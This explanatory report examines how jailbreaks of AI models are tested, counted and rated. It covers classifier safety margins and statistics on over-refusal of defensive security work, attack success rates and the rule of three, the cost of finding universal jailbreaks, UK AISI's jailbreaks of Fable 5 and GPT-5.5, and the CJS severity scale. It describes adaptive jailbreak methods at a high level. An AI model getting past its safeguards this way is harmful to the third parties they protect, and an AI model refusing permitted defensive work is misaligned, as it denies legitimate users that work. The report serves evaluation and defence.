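| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing attack code, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
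| Benign | Repairing simple or known flaws, managing patches, taking malware apart to study it, analysing logs | Allow, and treat any block as a probable error |

Even the first category involves weighing defensive uses against potential harm. Defenders regularly practise some of the prohibited activities, such as evading detection, but Anthropic bans them because they can do great harm and are common in real attacks. The scheme does not cover fraud that involves no technical attack.

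The programmer's request to repair the booking page could fall into any of the last three categories. It is benign if the flaw is simple, low-risk if the flaw is harder but other models could find it, and high-risk if only Fable 5 could find it. Neither the programmer nor the classifier can determine which applies until the model has looked at the code. The classifiers can also check an answer and block it, which helps, but they would then have to assess how hard the flaw was to find.

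Anthropic deals with such doubt by blocking too much. It sets the classifiers to block any request that doesn't look very clearly safe, including some it knows are probably harmless, and calls this band the safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. It knew the false alarms would frustrate users, but wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available. Anthropic trained a new classifier in June after a disputed report of a bypass, and the system began to flag harmless coding and debugging requests even more often. The announcement doesn't give a figure for the increase.

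The competition data give some idea of whom this kind of caution hurts. The models refused 12.2 percent of all the students' requests, counting evasive answers as refusals, as Campbell and colleagues did. The rate was 43.8 percent for strengthening a system's defences, 34.3 percent for analysing malware and zero for requests about logs. Anthropic now lists all three kinds of work as benign use. An attacker can switch to a model without safeguards, but a hospital's security staff may be allowed to use only the approved one.

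The margin also complicates the scoring of a safeguard test. A tester can count every answer that the classifier should have blocked, or only the answers that could do damage. A jailbreak that only produces answers within the margin counts as a failure only under the first method. Anthropic classes such jailbreaks as minor, which is partly reasonable, since the company would have preferred to allow most of those answers anyway. But the developer decides where the margin ends, and it has an obvious interest in finding that a reported jailbreak stayed within it.

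What counts as a failure can change over time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes an update that made the biology classifier trigger on many fewer harmless requests. Fable 5.2 still runs classifiers on every request, and Anthropic says it is working to reduce false alarms.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk. The same answer can therefore be correct for one customer and a failure for another. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), advanced cybersecurity work was at first open only to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. Checking customers in advance is the nearest equivalent to the signed rules of engagement in a penetration test, because staff can verify a person's authority when the model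 cannot. Even so, OpenAI warned that its checks might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no apparent connection to security.

### Compared with what?

Anthropic separates low-risk from high-risk searches for flaws by asking what other models can find. This is a judgement about uplift, the difference between what an attacker can do with the model and what they could have done without it. Testers can't measure uplift from the model's answer alone because they also need to know what the attacker could have done without the model, as a baseline.

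In notes to a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a user had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find the flaw when no other tool could, that would have been a serious failure. Getting the same answer from a model today provides no uplift, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

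If testers compare each new model only with the best one already on sale, every release can pass because it helps attackers only slightly more than the last, although the tenth model may be far more dangerous than the first. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) avoids this in biology and chemistry by using a fixed baseline. A model reaches the "high" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. However, testers using this baseline will eventually count answers as failures even when any rival product would give them and a refusal would protect nobody.

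OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI says so publicly and that it stays more protective than the other developer. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, so the date itself may not last.

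### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give one group of people the model, withhold it from a similar group and compare what they achieve. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind, run in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what they could contribute, not how well their safeguards held.

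The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They worked alone and without written procedures, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The researchers registered in advance that the main measure of success would be completing the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

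Four of the 77 people with AI managed it (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The AI group did better at some intermediate work. More of them succeeded in growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance), and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In the DNA task, however, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

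The main comparison had only nine successes in total, so its margin of error is wide. Within that margin, AI could have cut the chance of success to about a quarter, raised it more than two and a half times, or had any effect in between. A later analysis pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the range still included no benefit. The trial is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence about whether they helped novices to a lesser degree.

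The trial's control group had no AI, whereas a criminal in 2025 could already use older models. The trial therefore estimates how much AI in general helped beyond internet access, rather than how much one new release adds to the models already on sale.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a second study from the same period, found a much larger effect by measuring something else. It gave 57 novices hard biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, so people better at using the models might have gained even more.

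The two results are compatible, because answering a difficult question about a virus doesn't require keeping cells alive for weeks. The laboratory trial comes closer to the harm that safeguards exist to prevent. But a developer would reasonably treat a leaked answer as much more serious if it looked only at the computer-based study than if it looked only at the laboratory trial. Both studies also used models that developers have since replaced with far stronger ones, and laboratory trials are slow to repeat. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), ethical review, experiments and interpretation can take weeks to months, and a truly representative group of participants is probably impossible to recruit.

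### The hospital has outsiders too

A security professional could fairly object that much of this is familiar. The leaked appointment page exposed the names of patients, who didn't own the site. A clerk who looks up a neighbour's appointment out of spite is using a working system through a valid login, and security teams have long dealt with such insiders. Sinha and colleagues also draw a parallel with insider threats, though they apply it to AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. Scanners and attack tools have always served both attackers and defenders. Security professionals settled at least one of the resulting arguments in favour of openness, because they have long held that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers.

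This reply removes much of the difference, because neither harm to third parties nor a disputed boundary is unique to AI. But the hospital controls the site and has a duty to its patients, so its managers can decide that a clerk may open only certain records and treat anything else as a failure. A developer can also write rules, but it has no such relationship with the people its customers might attack. It also loses business when it blocks a harmless request, while strangers bear most of the damage when it lets a harmful one through. These incentives favour a narrow definition of failure, although Anthropic's wide margin shows that a developer can resist them.

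A deeper difference from penetration testing is that the seriousness of a jailbreak depends on a baseline, meaning what people could already do with other tools. If criminals had already published the hospital's appointment list, the page that leaks it would still be broken, and the testers would still report it. But a rival's new release can make a serious jailbreak trivial, even though the jailbroken model's answer hasn't changed. Developers can limit the problem by fixing the tasks, the grading and the comparison tools before a test begins, much as Hong and colleagues registered their measure of success. The testers can then say definitely whether the safeguards failed on those terms. However, if two developers choose different terms, one can report a failure and the other none for the same answer to the same request.

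## What a number of failed attacks proves

The same attack can give different results even when the terms of a test are fixed in advance. The hospital's booking page leaked the appointment list every time the programmer typed in the testers' input. But a language model generates its answer in small pieces and usually selects each piece partly at random, so it may refuse a request and then answer the identical request a minute later. The third condition of an informative test is that its findings are repeatable, so testers have to report how often an attack works, and a second team has to be able to get roughly the same figure.

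### From one result to a rate

The attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. Testers have to decide what counts as a success and what counts as an attempt, which can be one message, a whole conversation or hours of work by an automated attacker. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, counts an attack on an Anthropic model as a success only if at least four of five AI judges agree. An earlier version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), used a majority vote of three judges. A stricter panel can lower the rate even if the model hasn't changed.

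The choice of attacks matters just as much. MLCommons, an industry group that builds AI benchmarks, says organisations have trouble reproducing one another's results because they test with different informal collections of attacks. It proposes a fixed scheme for classifying attacks, so that two testers can at least cover the same kinds.

Gray Swan, the company that ran the bounties for Fable 5, uses the same tests on many developers' models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a benchmark that covers 54 models and measures the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 the rate was 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

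Both rates look low, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Independent attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 13% | 44% |
| 50 | 51% | 95% |
| 200 | 94% | over 99.9% |

A single attack is four times as likely to succeed against Gemini 4 Neon as against GPT-6.2 Astra. With fifty attempts, an attacker is less than twice as likely to succeed against Gemini 4 Neon, and with 200 the difference almost disappears. A low success rate per attempt is still useful, because every extra attempt takes the attacker time and gives the developer another chance to notice the account through monitoring.

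The table assumes that each attempt is a fresh draw from the benchmark's mix of attacks and requests. If instead 14 attacks in every 1,000 always worked and the rest never did, the average success rate would still be 1.4 percent, and somebody who tried 50 different attacks would still have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. But somebody who repeated one randomly chosen attack 50 times would have only a 1.4 percent chance.

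Real attempts are far from independent. In a competition that Gray Swan held in November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to AI models, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8 percent of the messages produced a break. If everyone had sent that many, each with an independent 2.8 percent chance, practically everyone would have succeeded. Only 1,179 people did, about one in four, with an average of 133 breaks each. Many of the others probably gave up early, while people who found something that worked used it again. The 2.8 percent therefore depends on the people who took part as much as on the models.

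### What zero successes can rule out

Developers would most like to report that every attack failed. Suppose a tester makes n random attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually set the upper limit for p at the value that makes this chance 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is below about 3/n, a result called the rule of three.

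A hundred failures, for example, are consistent with a success rate of up to 3 percent. At that rate, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so a hundred failures give little reassurance.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test of a system of classifiers that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to find one jailbreak that would get detailed answers to eight prohibited questions. An answer counted if it met at least half as many points of a marking scheme as the answer of a model without safeguards. The red-teamers found no jailbreak that met this standard on all eight questions.

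By the rule of three, the success rate should be below 3/198,000, or about one in 66,000, but this bound is much less solid than it looks. Each attempt here is a single query, while a universal jailbreak has to work on many queries. The attempts also weren't random draws. Someone with a promising idea will send many slightly different versions of it, and if the idea is bad they will all fail, so these 198,000 attempts contain much less information than 198,000 independent ones would.

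Hours are probably a better unit. The rule, applied to 1,736 hours without a success, gives an upper limit of one universal jailbreak in about 580 hours, which is less than four months of full-time work for one person. The test therefore can't rule out that a small group of people like the testers would break the system within a few weeks. Even this limit holds only if the developer reports every round of testing, not just the favourable ones.

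After 30 hours, one red-teamer had a jailbreak that got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues report this as a high-risk vulnerability. But a footnote in their paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a domain, and six out of eight is a majority. The testers may therefore have found a universal jailbreak by that definition, though not by the stricter standard of all eight questions.

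The paper compares this system with three others and finds it the most robust, with one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand. The system tested before it had five in 569,000, or 0.009 per thousand. At that older rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is no real evidence of an improvement. Even at the rate of the oldest system, which had 13 in 695,000, about one test in nine of this size would turn up one vulnerability or none. The paper shows convincingly that the new classifiers are much cheaper to run, but its robustness ranking depends on a single successful attack and could easily change with another week of testing.

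### Attackers who learn

The system with five vulnerabilities also shows that results depend on who attacks the safeguards. None of the 569,000 attempts in the bounty programme led to a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in detail, which by the rule of three implies a rate below one in 190,000. In another footnote, Cunningham and colleagues say that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The calculated rate applies only to the kind of attempts that the bounty hunters made, and the experts used other kinds.

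A lock with a four-digit code shows how large the difference can be. If a tester enters 300 random codes without success, the rule of three puts the chance that a random guess opens the lock below 1 percent. This is correct, since the real chance is one in 10,000. But if the lock clicks whenever a digit is right, a thief can find the digits one at a time in at most 40 tries, and the owner cannot estimate that risk from the 300 failures.

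A model's responses can serve the same purpose as the clicks. In February 2026 UK AISI published a technique called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which lets an attacker measure progress from a model's responses alone and improve the attack step by step. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls it the strongest approach to jailbreaking at the time and says it made jailbreaks easier to find again after defenders had gained ground.

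Adapting attacks to a model's replies doesn't always succeed. Trajectory Labs tried it for about five days on Opus 4.8, the stand-in for Fable 5. According to Anthropic, the firm got some answers to single requests and made limited progress on longer tasks, but found no universal jailbreak. Still, the Italian study *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* found that the safeguards stopped nearly all attacks that merely disguised a request in a fixed way, and that most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies.

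A successful attack is easier to interpret than a failed one, as it is in penetration testing. Testers can record a working jailbreak and run it a hundred times on the same version of the model, and the developer can do the same and compare the success rates. AI red-teaming can meet the condition of repeatable findings in this weaker form, but only for attacks that the testers thought of.

### What a jailbreak costs

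A government official may find it hard to judge whether 198,000 attempts is a lot. The cost of finding a jailbreak is easier to relate to real attackers, because a bored teenager and a criminal gang have different budgets. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, published such estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* in July 2026. FAR.AI's researchers broke known jailbreaks into basic components, recombined these automatically into new candidates, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under the same conditions. They called a candidate universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemistry or cybersecurity. They calculated what an attacker using their tools would spend, on average, to find a universal jailbreak.

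| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for cybersecurity alone, $58 for all domains tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |

The figures for the first two models rest on hundreds of successes. Those for the other two rest on none, and *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the technical report, describes them as statistical lower bounds. The reasoning resembles the rule of three. The researchers tested 1,000 random candidates. If none of them works, the share of working candidates is probably below 0.3 percent, so an attacker would have to test at least 333 on average to find one. Multiplying by the cost of testing a candidate then gives a minimum price. (The actual calculation also corrects for candidates that nearly duplicate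 each other.)

So the $14,000 depends partly on how long FAR.AI kept looking. If twice as many candidates had failed, the minimum would have roughly doubled, even though the safeguards were the same. The true cost could be $15,000 or $15 million. Even if it were known to be $14,000, that would deter the teenager but would hardly deter a gang of extortionists.

FAR.AI acknowledges that random search is also what a lazy attacker does. The researchers built another 500 candidates with expert guidance, which increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. They also held some attacks back. The leaderboard therefore doesn't measure how hard it would be for a skilled team to jailbreak Fable 5. It does show a very large difference between models that faced the same attacks, which matters for public safety because an attacker who fails with one model can move to another.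 Developers usually compare a new model only with their own previous one, and that comparison would not reveal the difference.

### Two accounts of the tests on Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic temporarily withdrew Fable 5 after a US government order that followed a reported jailbreak. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the US government, UK AISI, private firms and its own staff had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. Two weeks later CNAS, citing Anthropic's own system card, wrote that UK AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, multi-step work within days. The two accounts would leave readers with opposite impressions of how well the safeguards had held.

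The system card includes UK AISI's own account of its findings. Within a few hours, the institute's red-teamers developed a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions in areas such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they had extended it to tasks in which the model uses software tools over many steps, and it "sometimes" got the model to carry out several malicious steps. They could not reliably get the model to complete a long task, though they were modifying the attack in ways they thought might change that.

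Both accounts are consistent with the card, but each omits something important. CNAS gives the timing correctly but leaves out the word "sometimes" and the failure on complete tasks. It also puts the sentence right after one about a universal jailbreak of another model, so readers may assume the two results were alike. Anthropic doesn't mention UK AISI's jailbreak in its statement, though it does say that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks and that someone will probably find a universal one eventually.

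Much of the disagreement arises because the sources define "universal" differently. The near miss from January, if we take it as six answers out of eight, is a convenient case for testing these definitions.

| Source | What makes a jailbreak universal | Would six out of eight count? |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, footnote | It consistently works on a majority of questions in a domain | Yes, if it works consistently |
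| Cunningham and colleagues, main result | It answers all eight questions in enough detail | No |
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | It works on more than three quarters of requests in a domain | No, though seven would |
| Anthropic, system card for Fable 5 | It unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once | Probably, for equivalent cyber tasks |
| CNAS | The same added text works on many different requests, perhaps in unrelated domains | Probably |

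UK AISI's first jailbreak of Fable 5 worked in more than one area of hacking, so it might well count as universal under CNAS's definition. It probably doesn't under the system card's definition, because the tasks Anthropic had in mind include building ransomware and taking over a target system from start to finish. The card doesn't give the share of questions the jailbreak worked on, so nobody can apply FAR.AI's threshold.

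The definitions also conflate how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on with how far it gets on each. CNAS recommends rating them separately. What UK AISI achieved in the first few hours is worrying if the fear is that beginners will ask how to exploit a flaw. The failure on long tasks offers some reassurance to those who fear that a model will run a whole attack by itself, at least for the days the testing lasted. Outsiders had already quarrelled with Anthropic about definitions. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

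The other tests before launch show how much the results depend on the attacker. In the public bounty on Opus 4.8, 100,000 attempts produced two successes, each of which worked on only one task, a simpler one that defenders might also perform. The private bounty on Fable 5 itself produced no successes in 2,000 submissions. But the participants had to get the model to finish a task, so their failures don't contradict UK AISI's success with single questions.

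An unnamed partner tried known jailbreaks on the launch version of Fable 5, one request at a time, and Anthropic reports that the model complied with none of the requests. UK AISI attacked the same version and got answers to single requests within hours. The two may have asked the model different questions, but the most likely explanation is that UK AISI's staff built a new attack and adjusted it as they went, whereas the partner used old ones that Anthropic could have prepared for. The model's resistance to known jailbreaks was a poor indication of how it would do against a skilled team that same week.

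Rates are more useful for comparing models when the attacker and the tasks stay fixed. Anthropic's automated red-teamer got Fable 5 to complete 5 percent of the short hacking tasks, compared with 57 percent for Opus 4.8 and 73 percent for Opus 4.7 with their ordinary safeguards. This is strong evidence of improvement against this attacker, though Anthropic had trained the classifiers on similar attacks.

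### Six hours on GPT-5.5

UK AISI got a more decisive result two months earlier, on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the institute developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak drew prohibited content from the model on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in multi-step work with tools. It would be universal under every definition in the table above, at least within cybersecurity. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

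UK AISI had achieved less against Fable 5 after more than two days than it had against GPT-5.5 in six hours. Its incomplete result on long tasks is some evidence that Fable 5 was better defended. The difference in hours adds hardly any evidence, because the institute spent part of the two days adapting its methods to long tasks, and it had cautioned against such comparisons.

OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.5 also used attackers that adapt during a conversation. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports the worst-case rate at which the model resisted them, but a rate from a fixed set of such attacks would not show how quickly experts could develop a new one. For the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI's failure to break GPT-5.6 Sol in July suggests that the safeguards had become much better at stopping recombinations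 of known attacks. Neither OpenAI's search nor FAR.AI's failure shows how long UK AISI's staff would need to break the new safeguards. To find out whether they would need more than six hours, the same team would have to attack both models with the same tools and the same definition of success.

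## Why a jailbreak is not graded and repaired like a software flaw

UK AISI could not verify that OpenAI's updates had fixed the weakness it found in GPT-5.5. The hospital's testers, by contrast, retyped the same characters into the same box and confirmed within minutes that the booking page was fixed. They could trust that retest because the programmer had changed a few lines of code so that the database treats anything a visitor types as data. That change also stops attacks using characters the testers never thought to try.

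A language model has no equivalent of that change. It has to act on its users' words to be useful, and it has to use those same words to decide whether to refuse. Sinha and colleagues trace common software flaws to specific, isolated mistakes, such as unchecked input or a wrong setting, which a person can usually find by reading the code. When an AI model fails, people often can't tell why, so they have no faulty line to correct.

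### Moving a learned boundary

A developer trains a classifier on requests labelled "dangerous" or "harmless" until it gives most dangerous ones high scores and most harmless ones low scores. The developer then chooses a threshold and blocks every request that scores above it. CNAS describes the result as an approximate boundary. Better examples make it more accurate, but no model generalises perfectly to requests it hasn't seen, so attackers can always look for a dangerous request that scores below the threshold.

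When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer can add it and some reworded versions to the classifier's training examples. This moves the classifier's boundary near those examples, but a less similar version may still work. The developer can also lower the threshold for blocking, which stops more attacks of every kind but also blocks more legitimate work. For example, suppose a service receives 100 dangerous and 100,000 harmless requests a day. At the first threshold, its classifier blocks 95 percent of the dangerous requests and 1 percent of the harmless ones. At a lower threshold, it blocks 99 percent and 5 percent. The change stops four more dangerous requests a day but also blocks 4,000 more harmless ones.

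Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 in June had a similar drawback, since the new classifier flagged more harmless coding requests. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that the classifier blocks the disputed technique in over 99 percent of cases and that CAISI verified the figure. That is a proper retest, but the result is weaker than the hospital's. If one attempt in a hundred still succeeded, and the attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success in 69 attempts. The figure also covers only the reported technique, not similar ones.

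Some jailbreaks are hard to fix because honest users need the same answers. Willison (2026) quoted on his blog the argument that the disputed prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that removing the model's ability to answer them would make it worse at fixing bugs and checking patches.

According to Resilient Cyber, Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof shows that a working prompt always exists, but not how much time or money it would take to find one. Guardrails can still be useful if they make that search harder.

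Developers can do a lot about a jailbreak once they know of it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually implement a fix, and that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The launch version of Fable 5 resisted all 30 publicly known jailbreaks that one partner tried. By contrast, *Security Stress Test* (2026), an evaluation by FAR.AI, found that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A known jailbreak that still works may therefore reflect neglect rather than an unfixable flaw.

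A developer that runs its model on its own computers has an advantage over ordinary software vendors, because it can change the classifier for every customer at once. If two hundred clinics run a faulty booking package, each has to install the patch, and some will be late. The developer loses this advantage if it publishes the model's weights because, as Sinha and colleagues point out, nobody can repair the copies people have already downloaded.

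### Flaws that engineers learn to live with

Some conventional security flaws, such as Spectre and the weaknesses in the Border Gateway Protocol, also can't be fully repaired. Sinha and colleagues propose recording each AI weakness as a class and each working attack as a separate vulnerability. If the catalogues did this, Anthropic could mark the technique reported in June as repaired while leaving the broader class open.

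The proposal's entries would be hard to count. Software engineers can usually tell two flaws apart by the code that has to change. But two jailbreaks may differ only in their wording, and a retrained classifier may stop one, both or neither. Somebody would have to decide whether to count a thousand rewordings as one vulnerability or a thousand.

Sinha and colleagues think AI has one advantage over internet routing, in that its users are not yet tied to insecure designs. They recommend building systems whose security doesn't depend on the model behaving perfectly. The hospital could follow this advice by giving an AI assistant no access to patient records. But that would not protect a stranger from an attacker who uses a jailbroken model. Against this kind of harm, the developer has to provide most of the defences outside the model, by monitoring use and controlling who gets access.

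*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after it responds. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. These figures don't count misuse that both the method and the classifier missed. The false-alarm rate was 1 percent, or 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations, so the assessment includes a priority score for human reviewers. The method can't retract an answer Claude has already given, but Zhang and colleagues say it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

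Access control deals with the false alarms. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access for security professionals who pass Anthropic's checks, all with less blocking than ordinary customers face. The general models continue to block most cybersecurity work. If the hospital's testing firm passed the checks, Anthropic could tighten the public safeguards without stopping the firm's work. The checks would then become the weak point, because an impostor who passed them could do the work they unlock without a jailbreak.

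### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Since developers can't prevent every jailbreak, they need a way to decide which ones are urgent. After the US government's order of June 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a rating scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes.

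| Axis | Question | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does one success take an attacker beyond existing tools? | It adds nothing | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does the technique work? | One vulnerability only | Many different ones |
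| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns the known technique into a running attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

A jailbreak can score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation, because the first concerns skill at hacking and the second concerns skill at using language models. For example, it might give an expert hacker valuable help but take days of delicate prompting. Capability gain is lower when much of the output is wrong. If the model lists fifty supposed flaws and only three are real, the attacker still needs the expertise to pick out those three.

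The rater adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. Because a high score on one axis can make up for a low score on another, a public, effortless jailbreak could get a high total even if it revealed only what any textbook contains. To prevent this, Anthropic rates any jailbreak with zero capability gain as CJS-0, regardless of its scores on the other axes.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and help with an SQL injection taken from common tutorials is rated CJS-0. The flaw in the hospital's booking page was also an SQL injection, but CVSS would put it near the top of its scale. The ratings differ because CVSS rates the hole in the hospital's software, while CJS rates how much a jailbroken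 model adds to what an attacker could already do.

Raters may raise the provisional level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: a single output is severe enough on its own, no near-term repair is available, or the jailbreak combines with other open findings to make the risk materially worse. The first reason addresses a weakness of adding scores. A jailbreak that reveals one unknown, critical flaw in widely used software scores no points for breadth, although that flaw could do enormous damage.

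A floor also prevents a developer from calculating an embarrassing score and then arguing it down. But the developer can still give low marks on the individual axes, where criteria such as "significantly accelerates domain experts" leave a lot to judgement.

### One flaw, two dates

Anthropic illustrates uplift with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a tool that many Java programs use to record their activity. Log4Shell scored 10 out of 10 under CVSS (Beraud, 2024). The score describes features of the flaw itself, so it doesn't fall merely because scanners can now detect it.

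A jailbreak's CJS rating can fall over time. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been rated serious. The same jailbreak today has a capability gain of zero, so under the stopping rule it is rated CJS-0.

A score can't go down within one assessment, but a later assessment starts from a new baseline. A CJS rating is therefore hard to interpret without its date and a list of the tools the rater used for comparison. A government official who finds an old CJS-3 rating can't assume that the jailbreak is still dangerous, or that one rated CJS-1 is still minor if attackers have since made the technique public.

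A moving baseline is sensible for deciding what to repair first. It's a less satisfactory measure of how well a developer protects its model, because the tools used for comparison may include other AI models, and one company's carelessness can then lower the ratings of jailbreaks of another company's model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that in July, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300. If a rater treated the help those models would give once jailbroken as already available, a bypass of Fable 5 that produced the same help would score low. FAR.AI has proposed a fixed alternative, a minimum standard for safeguards made up entirely of defences that other developers already use.

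### Rival scales and their critics

CNAS proposed its own four axes in June for the US government to use. They overlap with Anthropic's, but some of the boundaries between them are different.

| What the rater considers | CJS | CNAS | CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage the flaw makes possible | Capability gain | Unlocks: how dangerous the content is, and whether people could get it elsewhere | Effect on the secrecy, correctness and running of the system |
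| Range of uses | Breadth, within cybersecurity | Universality, within one field or across several | No direct equivalent |
| Length of task | No separate axis | Depth: one exchange, a conversation or a long task by an AI agent | No direct equivalent |
| Effort to use it | Ease of weaponisation | Partly covered by diffusion | Difficulty of the attack and access it requires |
| Spread of the technique | Discoverability | Diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce it | Not in the basic score |

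CNAS's separate axis for depth would have been useful for UK AISI's interim result on Fable 5, because the rating would show that the jailbreak worked on single questions but not reliably on long tasks. A CJS rater would have to reflect that difference in the scores for capability gain or ease of weaponisation, and a reader who saw only the total could not identify it. CNAS doesn't combine its axes into a total. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce a reported jailbreak, try variants of it on other companies' models and match the response to the danger, from patching the flaw to ending public access.

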